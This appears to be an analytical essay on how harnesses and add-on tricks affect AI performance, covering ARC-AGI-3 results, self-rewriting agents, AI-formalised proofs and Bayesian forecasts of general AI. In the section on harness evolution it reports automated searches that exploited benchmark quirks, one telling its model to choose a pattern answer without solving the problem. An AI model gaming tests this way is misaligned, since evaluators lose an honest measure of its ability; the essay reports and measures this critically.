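ARC-AGI-3 gives a more precise comparison, because researchers have run the same models on the same games with different harnesses. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, released this benchmark in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys or select a cell. The player has to work out what the keys do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine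 what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered including a game only if at least two finished it.

The scoring rewards quick learning. If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI system takes *a* moves, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, though the credit for beating the human figure is capped. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%.

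A score of 100% is a demanding standard, because *h* comes only from people who finished the level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games form a semi-private set for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The other half form a fully private set for competitions. Developers can study the public games and adapt their systems to them, so a high score on them is much weaker evidence of general ability than the same score on hidden games.

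Chollet wanted to keep task-specific harnesses out of the official results. According to The Decoder, he argued that true general AI shouldn't need people to guide it through a task that ordinary humans can do without help. The foundation worried that a designer might build a harness around games they had already seen, or around the general style of ARC-AGI-3 games, so that the score would partly measure the designer's intelligence. The official test therefore gave models no tools, only the same few sentences telling them that they were playing a game and should try to win. Under these conditions, the best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%.

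To show that harness results don't carry over, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game is among the three that the foundation lists as the researchers' targets, although the foundation and The Decoder both present the results as a contrast between a familiar game and an unfamiliar one. If that list is complete, the harness worked very well on one new game and failed on another. The harness would still be unreliable, but its success on TR87 would weaken the claim that hand-made strategies never transfer.

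### What harnesses added on the public games

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results from harnesses, and the developers measured nearly all of these results themselves. In April 2026 the foundation added its own harness, which had as much human knowledge built in as possible and scored 95.3% on the public games. The entry was a warning that a high score on the list can come from people's knowledge of how to play.

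By July, other harnesses had reached similar scores without containing solutions to particular games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one of them, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model decide which parts of the picture are objects, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. It scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

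Schema's method would help with any game that has fixed rules a player can discover, but not much with running a shop. It is therefore between a task-specific trick and a general-purpose one. Under the foundation's rules, it counts as tailored to this kind of test.

Bigio and Sanders found a simpler reason for low scores. OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although OpenAI says it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that compacts the conversation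 instead of deleting messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Sergey Rodionov of the company SingularityNET measured how much several further tricks helped in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Models played the public games inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with files, a command line and Python. In the plainest version, the model only had to keep a written description of how the game seemed to work. In the most elaborate version, the model also had to write the rules as a program, simplify that program regularly and check that it reproduced every past screen exactly.

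Together, the two studies show what different additions did for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, on the public games:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept between moves, plus compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex with files, a command line, Python and written notes | 96.0% |
| The same, plus a tested program of the game's rules | 98.8% |

Most of the improvement came before the most specialised trick was added. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Rodionov's harness also included prompts for analysing failed attempts and allowed far more moves per level. The model might also have seen the public games during training. That is less of a worry for GPT-5.4, an older model. It scored 0.2% on the hidden games in March and 34.2% on the public ones with the plainest version of Rodionov's harness at the same reasoning setting. The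 choice of games is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model already had much of the ability but no good way to use it in the official test.

General tools don't always help this much. In May the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an agent that has memory and can run code, to play the public games. It scored 5.2% and cost $2,912.

Rodionov's experiment also covers three generations of models, so it can show whether the elaborate version became less useful as they improved.

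| Model and reasoning setting | Written notes | Tested program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% |

The elaborate program's advantage in points goes up and down without a clear trend. As a share of the points still missing, it was largest for the newest model. At the extra-high setting, the program removed 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. But this partly reflects how close the scores are to a perfect score, and most of it may come from the two games that the plainer version didn't finish. Each version also played each game only once. At the maximum setting, both versions completed all 183 levels, and the elaborate one mainly saved moves while using more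 than three times as many tokens, weighted by price.

Changing the model usually mattered more than changing the harness. Averaged over four versions of the harness, the score rose from 34.4% with GPT-5.4 at the high setting to 72.5% with GPT-5.5 at extra high. The best and worst versions differed by 5 to 14 points at any one setting. An earlier agent of the same kind, in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), improved from 41% to 58% when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4. Requiring a program without checks or simplification lowered GPT-5.5's score.

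One of Rodionov's later additions resembles the nudge that Andon Labs gave its shopkeeper. In one run, GPT-5.5 with the elaborate harness got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8% on a game in which the plainest version reached 90.6%. Rodionov then brought back a prompt from an older agent. If the model had lost and used more than 50 moves on a level since its last reminder, the software sent a new reminder that it might be missing something and should make a different plan. The average score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, though a faster connection to the game may have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol still had this reminder available when it finished every level.

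Specialised harnesses were also losing their advantage over general-purpose ones. Strands Agents, a general kit for building agents, scored a reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. Its harness kept the full history in a log outside the context window and retrieved only the relevant parts. The research behind this design found that Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens to reach similar scores. In August, NVIDIA reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and presented the system as a general design for long tasks. Both results came from organisations promoting their own software.

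### GPT-6 Astra and the provider adapter

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to do well on the hidden games. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that it scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the standard harness and 99.9% with what the foundation calls a provider adapter.

The adapter does much the same as the two settings that OpenAI turned on in July. It keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. The foundation found that, at the maximum reasoning setting, the test cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it. With the adapter, reasoning effort also made little difference to the score, which stayed above 98% at both the maximum and medium settings. Without it, the score fell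 from 62.7% at maximum to 38.6% at medium.

The adapter is a general-purpose trick, because it contains no knowledge of the games and OpenAI uses the same functions for office work and programming. Chollet's objection to hand-made harnesses therefore doesn't apply to it. The website Noqta said that switching the settings on was closer to fixing a mistake in how the model was run than to tuning it for the test. The adapter removes a handicap that people taking the test don't have, since they remember their own thoughts from one move to the next.

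One reason to still report the standard score is that each company designs its own adapter, so a comparison between companies could partly reflect differences in software. Noqta also points out that no harness is neutral, because even a rule for deleting old messages favours some models over others. The foundation now publishes both scores separately.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from the gap. The July results make this hard to accept, because similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games. Unless the hidden games are far easier, most of the rise from there to 99.9% must have come from a better model.

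ARC Prize has contradicted itself on whether the hidden games are harder than the public ones. It wrote in its paper that they were much harder, for both people and AI, but its current testing policy says that the public games are harder and that models should do better on the hidden ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on hidden ones, which fits the paper. One model's scores can't settle the matter, but they don't suggest that easy hidden games explain GPT-6 Astra's result.

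The standard harness may also have changed between March and September. According to the March instructions, the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. By July, OpenAI had found that old messages disappeared in long games. In September, the foundation described a harness that lets a model keep notes of its choice for the whole game. These could be two descriptions of the same design. But if notes now survive where old messages used to disappear, the harness's memory has improved, and some of the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% would come from that change in the test. The change in policy is clearer. In March the foundation said it would use no harness for official scores, but since September it has accepted general memory functions as a second official condition.

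The foundation announced its latest results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures. The table lists them beside the earlier official scores. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8, the best verified score at the end of June, comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten), an essay about a harness that rewrites itself.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
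|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In nine months, the best score without an adapter rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Even if a change in the harness contributed, newer models need less help to do well on these games. They still benefit from it, though, as the adapter added 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. One reason may be that OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that deletes this reasoning removes something the models have learned to use. Better models could become more dependent on a lasting trick of this kind.

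One task-specific trick seems to have become something the model does itself. Schema and Rodionov's elaborate harness required models to write down a game's rules as a program. Kamradt observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules by itself and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. The foundation had predicted in its paper that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up in models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1.

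### Small models on limited hardware

Tricks played a larger part in the foundation's 2026 competition, where teams had to run their systems on limited hardware without internet access, so they could not use the best commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and no team met the conditions for the $700,000 grand prize.

Tufa Labs had already won an earlier stage with a harness called the Duck, in which the model writes code to study the game and the software removes the oldest messages to make room. According to ARC Prize, the team thought the harness should stay light and leave decisions to the model. Hand-crafted tools had hurt performance, and the gains came from better base models and letting the model see images.

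Simon Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), he credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. But a large share of these choices served to fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto one graphics card. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored some of its weights with three bits each, and moved some of the working memory to the host computer. A company with more hardware could leave out much of this without losing ability.

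The game-playing part of the agent was fairly simple. The model tested ideas about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder didn't train the weights on the test games, so his system learned each new game through notes, somewhat as Brandon Wilson suggests a general AI could, though over hours rather than months.

### Simple and elaborate harnesses in programming

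In programming, simple harnesses have often matched elaborate ones. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its own set of tasks. Neither product did significantly better than the plainer harnesses METR normally uses. This result agrees with Liu and Han's larger comparison.

In Liu and Han's results, Claude Code, the elaborate harness, did slightly worse than the minimal harness with the weakest of the four models and slightly better with the strongest. These differences are small, and Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models, so the pattern may have nothing to do with model strength. But if there is a trend, it goes against the idea that better models make elaborate harnesses useless.

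Anthropic's experiment, in which a single agent produced a broken game maker and the three-agent harness produced a working one, probably came out differently because the task was different. Liu and Han's benchmark came with a stated fault to repair and tests for the result, so the model didn't have to decide what to build. A one-sentence request for a game maker leaves nearly every decision open, and a program that looks finished may fail when a person uses it. The harness had a planner to make those decisions and an evaluator to test the program.

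Benchmarks with automatic scoring may therefore underestimate how much tricks help in ordinary work, where tasks are often vague and results are hard to check. They may also overstate how quickly newer models stop needing tricks.

### Which tricks disappeared and which remained

Tricks that correct a particular model's bad habit have become obsolete the fastest. Context resets were essential with Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, but unnecessary with Opus 4.5, released two months later. The sprints lasted only until Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The number of such fixes in late 2025 was a poor measure of how much work remained, because a single new model could make several of them unnecessary.

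Hand-made knowledge of particular games also lost its importance. In April, reaching 95.3% on the public games required a harness filled with human knowledge. By September, a model with only a good memory did better on games its developers had never seen.

Some of this knowledge may have moved into training, where it is harder to detect. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the same matching of numbers to colours as those benchmarks, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A company could similarly train a model on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. This would be less effective because the hidden games use different mechanics from the public ones, but it could still help. A shorter harness is therefore only partial evidence that a model has become more general.

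The tricks that lasted give a model what intelligence can't replace. A model needs a way to act, such as a command line, and a record of its work that lasts beyond the context window. People need both too. Independent checking also lasted, but only for work at the edge of what a model can do. It will probably remain useful there, since even skilled programmers have their code reviewed.

Agents still need tricks to carry information forward, but the tricks have changed. Agents went from context resets to compaction, and from written notes to stored reasoning that only the provider can read. Gemini 4 Argon's score still halves when the harness carries information forward badly.

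Success without tricks on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't yet extend to most work. The benchmark's games are short, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Kamradt called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call the model general AI. A month later, the same model fell short of Epoch AI's standard on every office task.

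## Can tricks speed up progress, and can AI systems make their own?

If newer models need fewer fixes to do the same work, engineers may get some of a newer model's abilities early by adding fixes to an older one. Some well-known forecasts depend on this. Since 2025, AI systems have also been doing part of the engineering themselves.

### Schlep and unhobbling

Forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2023 post "Scale, schlep, and systems", on the blog Planned Obsolescence, attributes progress in language models to two kinds of work. Scale means training larger models on more data and using computation more efficiently. Schlep means the unglamorous engineering that turns a model into a useful system, such as improving its prompts or connecting it to a search engine.

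Cotra's main example of schlep is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. She compared a model without it to someone who has to answer every exam question on the spot. The technique works only on models above a certain size and helps larger ones more. Cotra expected other aids to help larger models more too, just as a scratchpad helps a brilliant mathematician more than a six-year-old.

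Some tedious engineering work attracts users without making a system more capable. ChatGPT used basically the same technology as InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model with a small following, but it had a simpler interface and reached 100 million users within two months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner called much the same work "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He named three limits that kept a model from working like a remote employee. The model started each job without the background a new employee picks up in the first weeks, it could not think about a problem for long, and it could not use a computer as people do. He expected companies to overcome all three by about 2027.

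He also suggested that fitting AI into businesses would take longer than unhobbling it. Companies would still be building systems around one generation of models when a better one arrived that could simply start work like a new colleague. They would leave much of that engineering unfinished, and the economic value of AI would jump.

Cotra called scale "by far the biggest factor" in progress up to 2023. Schlep mattered more in later models. For example, reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o1 and o3 more capable overall than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Cotra also imagined a model that could work on one question for days while writing notes to itself, and agents now do this. She thought agents built on GPT-4-level models could be much more useful within five years, but this is hard to test because developers moved on to better models.

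OpenAI dealt with one of Aschenbrenner's three obstacles, short thinking, within months, when it released o1 in September 2024. The missing background has been harder to fix, and it is close to the ability that Patel says models lack. Aschenbrenner's date has not passed, but in November 2026 no model met Epoch AI's standard on any of its office tasks. His idea that better models would overtake the engineering has some support. Anthropic's engineer could drop context resets when a new model arrived after two months, so a company that took three months to build them would have finished too late.

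### How much training a trick is worth

A trick that helps with arithmetic is hard to compare to one that helps with programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with a trick, and a model without the trick would need more training computation, *C*′, to reach the same score, the trick's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

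Toolformer shows how the calculation works. Researchers at Meta took a small language model, trained with about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and taught it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. It then beat GPT-3, whose training used about 20 times as many operations (3.1 × 10²³), on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The true gain is more than 20-fold, because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than equally well. Teaching it the tools took only about 0.1% of the original training computation.

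| Trick | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra computation at each use |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | None |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that tries many actions and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

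If developers increased training computation fourfold every year, a gain of 20 would bring a given score forward by a little over two years, but only on tasks the trick helps with. More training computation usually helps with almost everything, whereas Toolformer gained nothing in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' results rather than their own experiments. They found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they looked at more recent models on different tests.

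The unit also fails when a model cannot do a task at all without the trick, because no amount of extra training would match the trick's effect. Aschenbrenner's remote employee depends on such tricks, including letting a model operate a computer.

### When the model can't do the task

Sceptics of schlep object that a system's abilities depend almost entirely on its model, so a harness adds little where the model lacks the ability. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an example with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks that require it to produce a plan. A better harness raised the share of tasks on which the model delivered any plan from 59% to 88%, largely by stopping it from getting stuck in loops. On tasks where the model could already deliver a plan, quality barely changed. The average score rose by 0.011 on the tasks used for development and 0.022 on new ones, both within noise.

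The strongest models may also have little to gain, for the opposite reason. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites a finding that these models benefit less from harness updates than mid-tier models do. This limits Cotra's argument about the scratchpad, because a better model makes more use of an aid only while it still has trouble without it.

The objection is therefore mostly right about what tricks can do, but tricks still speed up progress when a model has an ability it can't yet use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol already had most of the ability it needed for the ARC-AGI-3 games, and two settings that preserved its memory nearly tripled its score.

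### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Until recently, people had to find these obstacles by reading through failed attempts. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

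Their system starts with one programming agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that has a command line and a crude editor. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of all working versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have another model, OpenAI's o1, read a record of the agent's failures and propose one improvement.
3. Have the agent make this change to its own code.
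4. Test the new version on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The share of SWE-bench problems the agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. It gave itself an editor that could change part of a file, and it learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. A version without the archive, which always modified its latest agent, reached only 23%, and one without self-editing, in which the original agent made all the changes, reached 39%.

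One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best openly available agent built by people solved 51% of the same 200 problems, so the machine had roughly caught up with human engineers. People still did some of the design. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rule for picking parents, which the system could not change, and they asked o1 for general improvements and warned it against fixes for a single project.

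The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the problems, against 19% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, an agent evolved with o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. These results now look modest beside those of better models. In Liu and Han's comparison, a small open model in a minimal harness solved 71.5% of a larger set of SWE-bench problems.

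### Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) made the search simpler and much faster in *Meta-Harness*. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposes new harnesses for a model whose weights stay fixed. It can read the code, scores and full working records of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding case, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

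The full records were essential. On a text-sorting task, the typical candidate scored 34.6% when the proposing agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it could read everything. An engineer would probably also struggle to fix a program from its test scores alone. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when programming agents became good enough to trace failures through such records.

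Their best harness solved 76.4% of TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Harnesses that people had built for the same model ranged from 58.0% to 81.8%. But the search started from two of these, one of which already scored 74.7%, and used the same 89 tasks as the final test. The text-sorting harness is better evidence of a general improvement. It averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that weren't used to develop it, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-made harness.

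### How much of the gain is real?

A search that tests dozens of harnesses also makes dozens of attempts at the same tasks, and some succeed by luck. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, therefore compared an automatic search with five independent attempts per task. They tested three models on a corrected version of the command-line benchmark. In one condition, the system could run the tests that decide whether a task is solved, and in another it had to judge its own work. They also tested the evolved harness on tasks not used in the search.

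| Method | Without tests | With tests | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | – |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% | 63.2% |

Repeated attempts did best in both conditions, and the evolved harness brought no average gain on new tasks. Without tests, the harness lowered the score of one strong model, GPT-5.4, from 75.3% to 69.7%. A harness may have little room to improve results on these tasks, because models need only a command line and a short prompt for most of the ones they can solve.

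Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided such gains into three parts. They gave the original harness as much computation as the evolved one and counted any improvement as the effect of extra computation. They then removed shortcuts that exploited quirks of the benchmark and counted the drop as overfitting. The remainder was an upper limit on the real improvement. One evolved harness gained 6.9 points on a creativity test, but the original gained 5.1 points from the same extra computation, so better design accounted for at most 1.8 points.

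Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search method with a significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. In 21 of the 35 practice questions for one mathematics test, one answer was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This answer was right every time. All three search methods found the pattern, and one instructed its model to choose that answer without solving the problem.

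The strangest case involved household tasks in a simulated home. The search produced a 503-line program that succeeded every time and never called the language model. The program listed 47 objects and where to find them, and it included rules such as using the fridge to cool something. The AI system had written a small expert system, with the same kind of task-specific knowledge that McDermott's team put into XCON.

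The results were better in programming, where most of the significant gains were neither shortcuts nor extra computation. *Raven* (2026) also reports gains of up to 15.4 points on unseen tasks in seven benchmarks. Its fixes addressed problems such as running out of the reasoning budget or finishing too early. A model can make these mistakes in almost any task, so it makes sense that the fixes carried over while a list of kitchen objects would not.

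### Self-rewriting agents on ARC-AGI-3

The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test of whether a system can make useful tricks for itself. Two self-rewriting entries on ARC Prize's community list did poorly on the public games. In April 2026, a-evolve scored 12.3% at a cost of $5,300, using a group of agents with nine skills it had extracted from records of earlier play. Continual Harness, which rewrites its own instructions, memory, skills and helper agents as it plays, scored 20.5% in June for $774.

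Simpler designs made by people did better at the time. TELL, a single agent that kept confirmed knowledge in one memory file, appeared on the same day as a-evolve and scored 43.9% for $1,406. The entries may have used different models, so the gap may not be due to their designs alone, but self-rewriting wasn't enough to compete.

Wang and colleagues had more success in July by starting from a good hand-made harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with this harness fixed, 59.3% when it could revise its memory, and 77.5% when it could also write its own skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, improved from 21.1% to 38.2%. The models wrote tools for jobs such as comparing successive screens and marking routes. These tools raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the game TR87 from 11.8% to 100%.

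The games suit this method because they leave much room for improvement and show a player's progress in detail. Even so, neither model got above 9% on BP35, the game on which an earlier harness had made no difference to Opus 4.6. The designers of the hand-made harness had reported perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5, so a better model solved a game that these two could not solve with tools they had made themselves.

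### Two proofs by teams of agents

A larger example of AI systems doing laborious work is formalising mathematical proofs, which means rewriting them for a proof checker such as Lean. Papers for human readers skip steps that seem obvious, but a Lean proof must include all of them, and any earlier results it relies on must be formalised too if nobody has done so yet.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and mathematicians expected a full formalisation of the proof to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed one in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem,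 said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, though he thought it showed a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

People still built the system in which the agents worked. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes Prove2Me, a platform that arranges mathematical statements in a tree, splits the work into parts that agents can do in parallel, and tracks which theorems depend on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people supplied a one-line statement of the goal, occasional comments on priorities, and a harness based on Prove2Me, but no mathematics during the run. The agents also had the published proof to follow and Lean to check their work.

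The classification of finite simple groups has a longer proof. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American puts the original proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a Lean community discussion in November 2024, Buzzard bet that AI would formalise the proof in Lean before people did. Another member of the community thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof.

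Less than two years later, Axiom Math announced in "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had done the job in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so the agents had to repair some of the mathematics as well as translate it.

### If machines make the tricks

How long it takes to build general AI depends on the rate of work as much as on the number of fixes needed. Many people who expect a long wait reason that general AI will need many fixes and that people make fixes slowly. If it needed 30,000 fixes and 100 engineers each completed one a week, the work would take almost six years. The Fermat agents proved about 30,000 theorems in 11 days. If AI systems can make the fixes, then the need for many of them is weak evidence of a long wait.

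Theorems are unusually easy to produce this way, though. An agent can immediately check a proof with Lean, and a correct proof stays correct whatever the other agents do. Harness fixes are less independent. *HarnessCompass* (2026) notes that when a search revises prompts, tools and memory together, the changes interfere with each other and their separate gains don't add up. Sculley and colleagues described the same problem in older machine-learning systems.

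Most office work also has no automatic score. Andon Labs could not tell within an afternoon whether a new rule made Luna a better manager. Trying 60 harnesses for a month each would take five years in one shop, or one month in 60 shops. People could grade the results, as Epoch AI's staff do, but then the speed of the search depends on how fast they grade. If the system grades itself, it may get worse, as GPT-5.4 did.

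Searching for fixes is more expensive when they don't carry over from one model to another. *Self-Harness* (2026), which has a model improve its own harness without help from people or a stronger model, starts from the observation that a good harness for one model may not suit another. A company would then have to repeat the search whenever it changed models. Keeping a record of why earlier changes were made helps a little. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a record added an average of 2.36 points in ten programming runs.

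Either problem is manageable without the other. If a task has a reliable score, a system can make new fixes for it in hours, so it hardly matters if they don't work elsewhere. If fixes carry over, a system can develop them on tasks with a score and use them on tasks without one. The hard cases are jobs that have no score and need their own fixes, such as the slides of Patel's biologist. She would have to check 60 sets of answers for a system to search through 60 harnesses.

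## How much should the need for tricks change a forecast?

Fixes that machines can make and check within hours are a weaker reason to expect a long wait for general AI than fixes that take up a specialist's time. The two calculations below use invented figures to show how far such reasons can move a forecast, and the published forecasts after them use real estimates.

### Updating on two pieces of evidence

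To revise a belief with Bayes' rule, the standard method, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose each of the four combinations of near or far and simple or composite starts at 25%. The first piece of evidence is that today's systems need many tricks. The second is that new models let engineers delete task-specific tricks.

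| Hypothesis | Start | Chance of first evidence | After first | Chance of second evidence | After second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and simple | 25% | 0.5 | 15.4% | 0.8 | 30.5% |
| Near and composite | 25% | 0.9 | 27.7% | 0.5 | 34.4% |
| Far and simple | 25% | 0.9 | 27.7% | 0.3 | 20.6% |
| Far and composite | 25% | 0.95 | 29.2% | 0.2 | 14.5% |

For "near and simple", the first step is 25% × 0.5 = 12.5%. The four products add up to 81.25%, and dividing 12.5% by that total gives 15.4%. The chance of "near" falls from 50% to 43%, and "composite" rises from 50% to 57%. The second step repeats the calculation with these new probabilities, which raises "near" to 65% and lowers "composite" to 49%.

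The first update is small because all four hypotheses predict plenty of tricks. Even if a simple general learner were two years away, companies would be selling the models they have now and patching them. AlphaGo relied on human games and hand-made features only 19 months before AlphaGo Zero did without them.

Someone more convinced of the "further off" reading might lower the first figure in the table from 0.5 to 0.2, which would bring "near" down to 37%. Lowering "near" to 20% would require an average of about 0.23 across the two "near" hypotheses, meaning there would be less than a one-in-four chance of seeing systems full of tricks if general AI were close. That is hard to defend given how AI has developed in other fields. The starting probability matters more than these figures. Someone who began with "near" at 20% would go to 16% after the first piece of evidence and 32% after the second.

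The second update is larger but easier to dispute. Engineers may be able to delete a trick from the harness only because the developer has trained the same knowledge into the model. If that is common, the second piece of evidence is fairly likely even if general AI is far off. With chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, "near" ends at 48% instead of 65%. If new models had not let engineers delete tricks, the original figures would have put "near" at 28%.

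A trend can be more informative than a count because its probability varies more between the hypotheses. In the table, the probability of the count varies by less than a factor of two, and that of the trend by a factor of four. A count also rises when companies attempt harder jobs or take more care over safety, and it doesn't show how many tricks are still to come. A trend measured on a fixed set of jobs avoids most of these problems, but it can still mislead because engineers probably remove the easiest tricks first.

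### From missing pieces to dates

Suppose general AI needs one more idea, that finding it takes 20 years on average, and that the chance of finding it next year is the same however long researchers have already looked. The chance of finding it within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/20), or 22% for five years.

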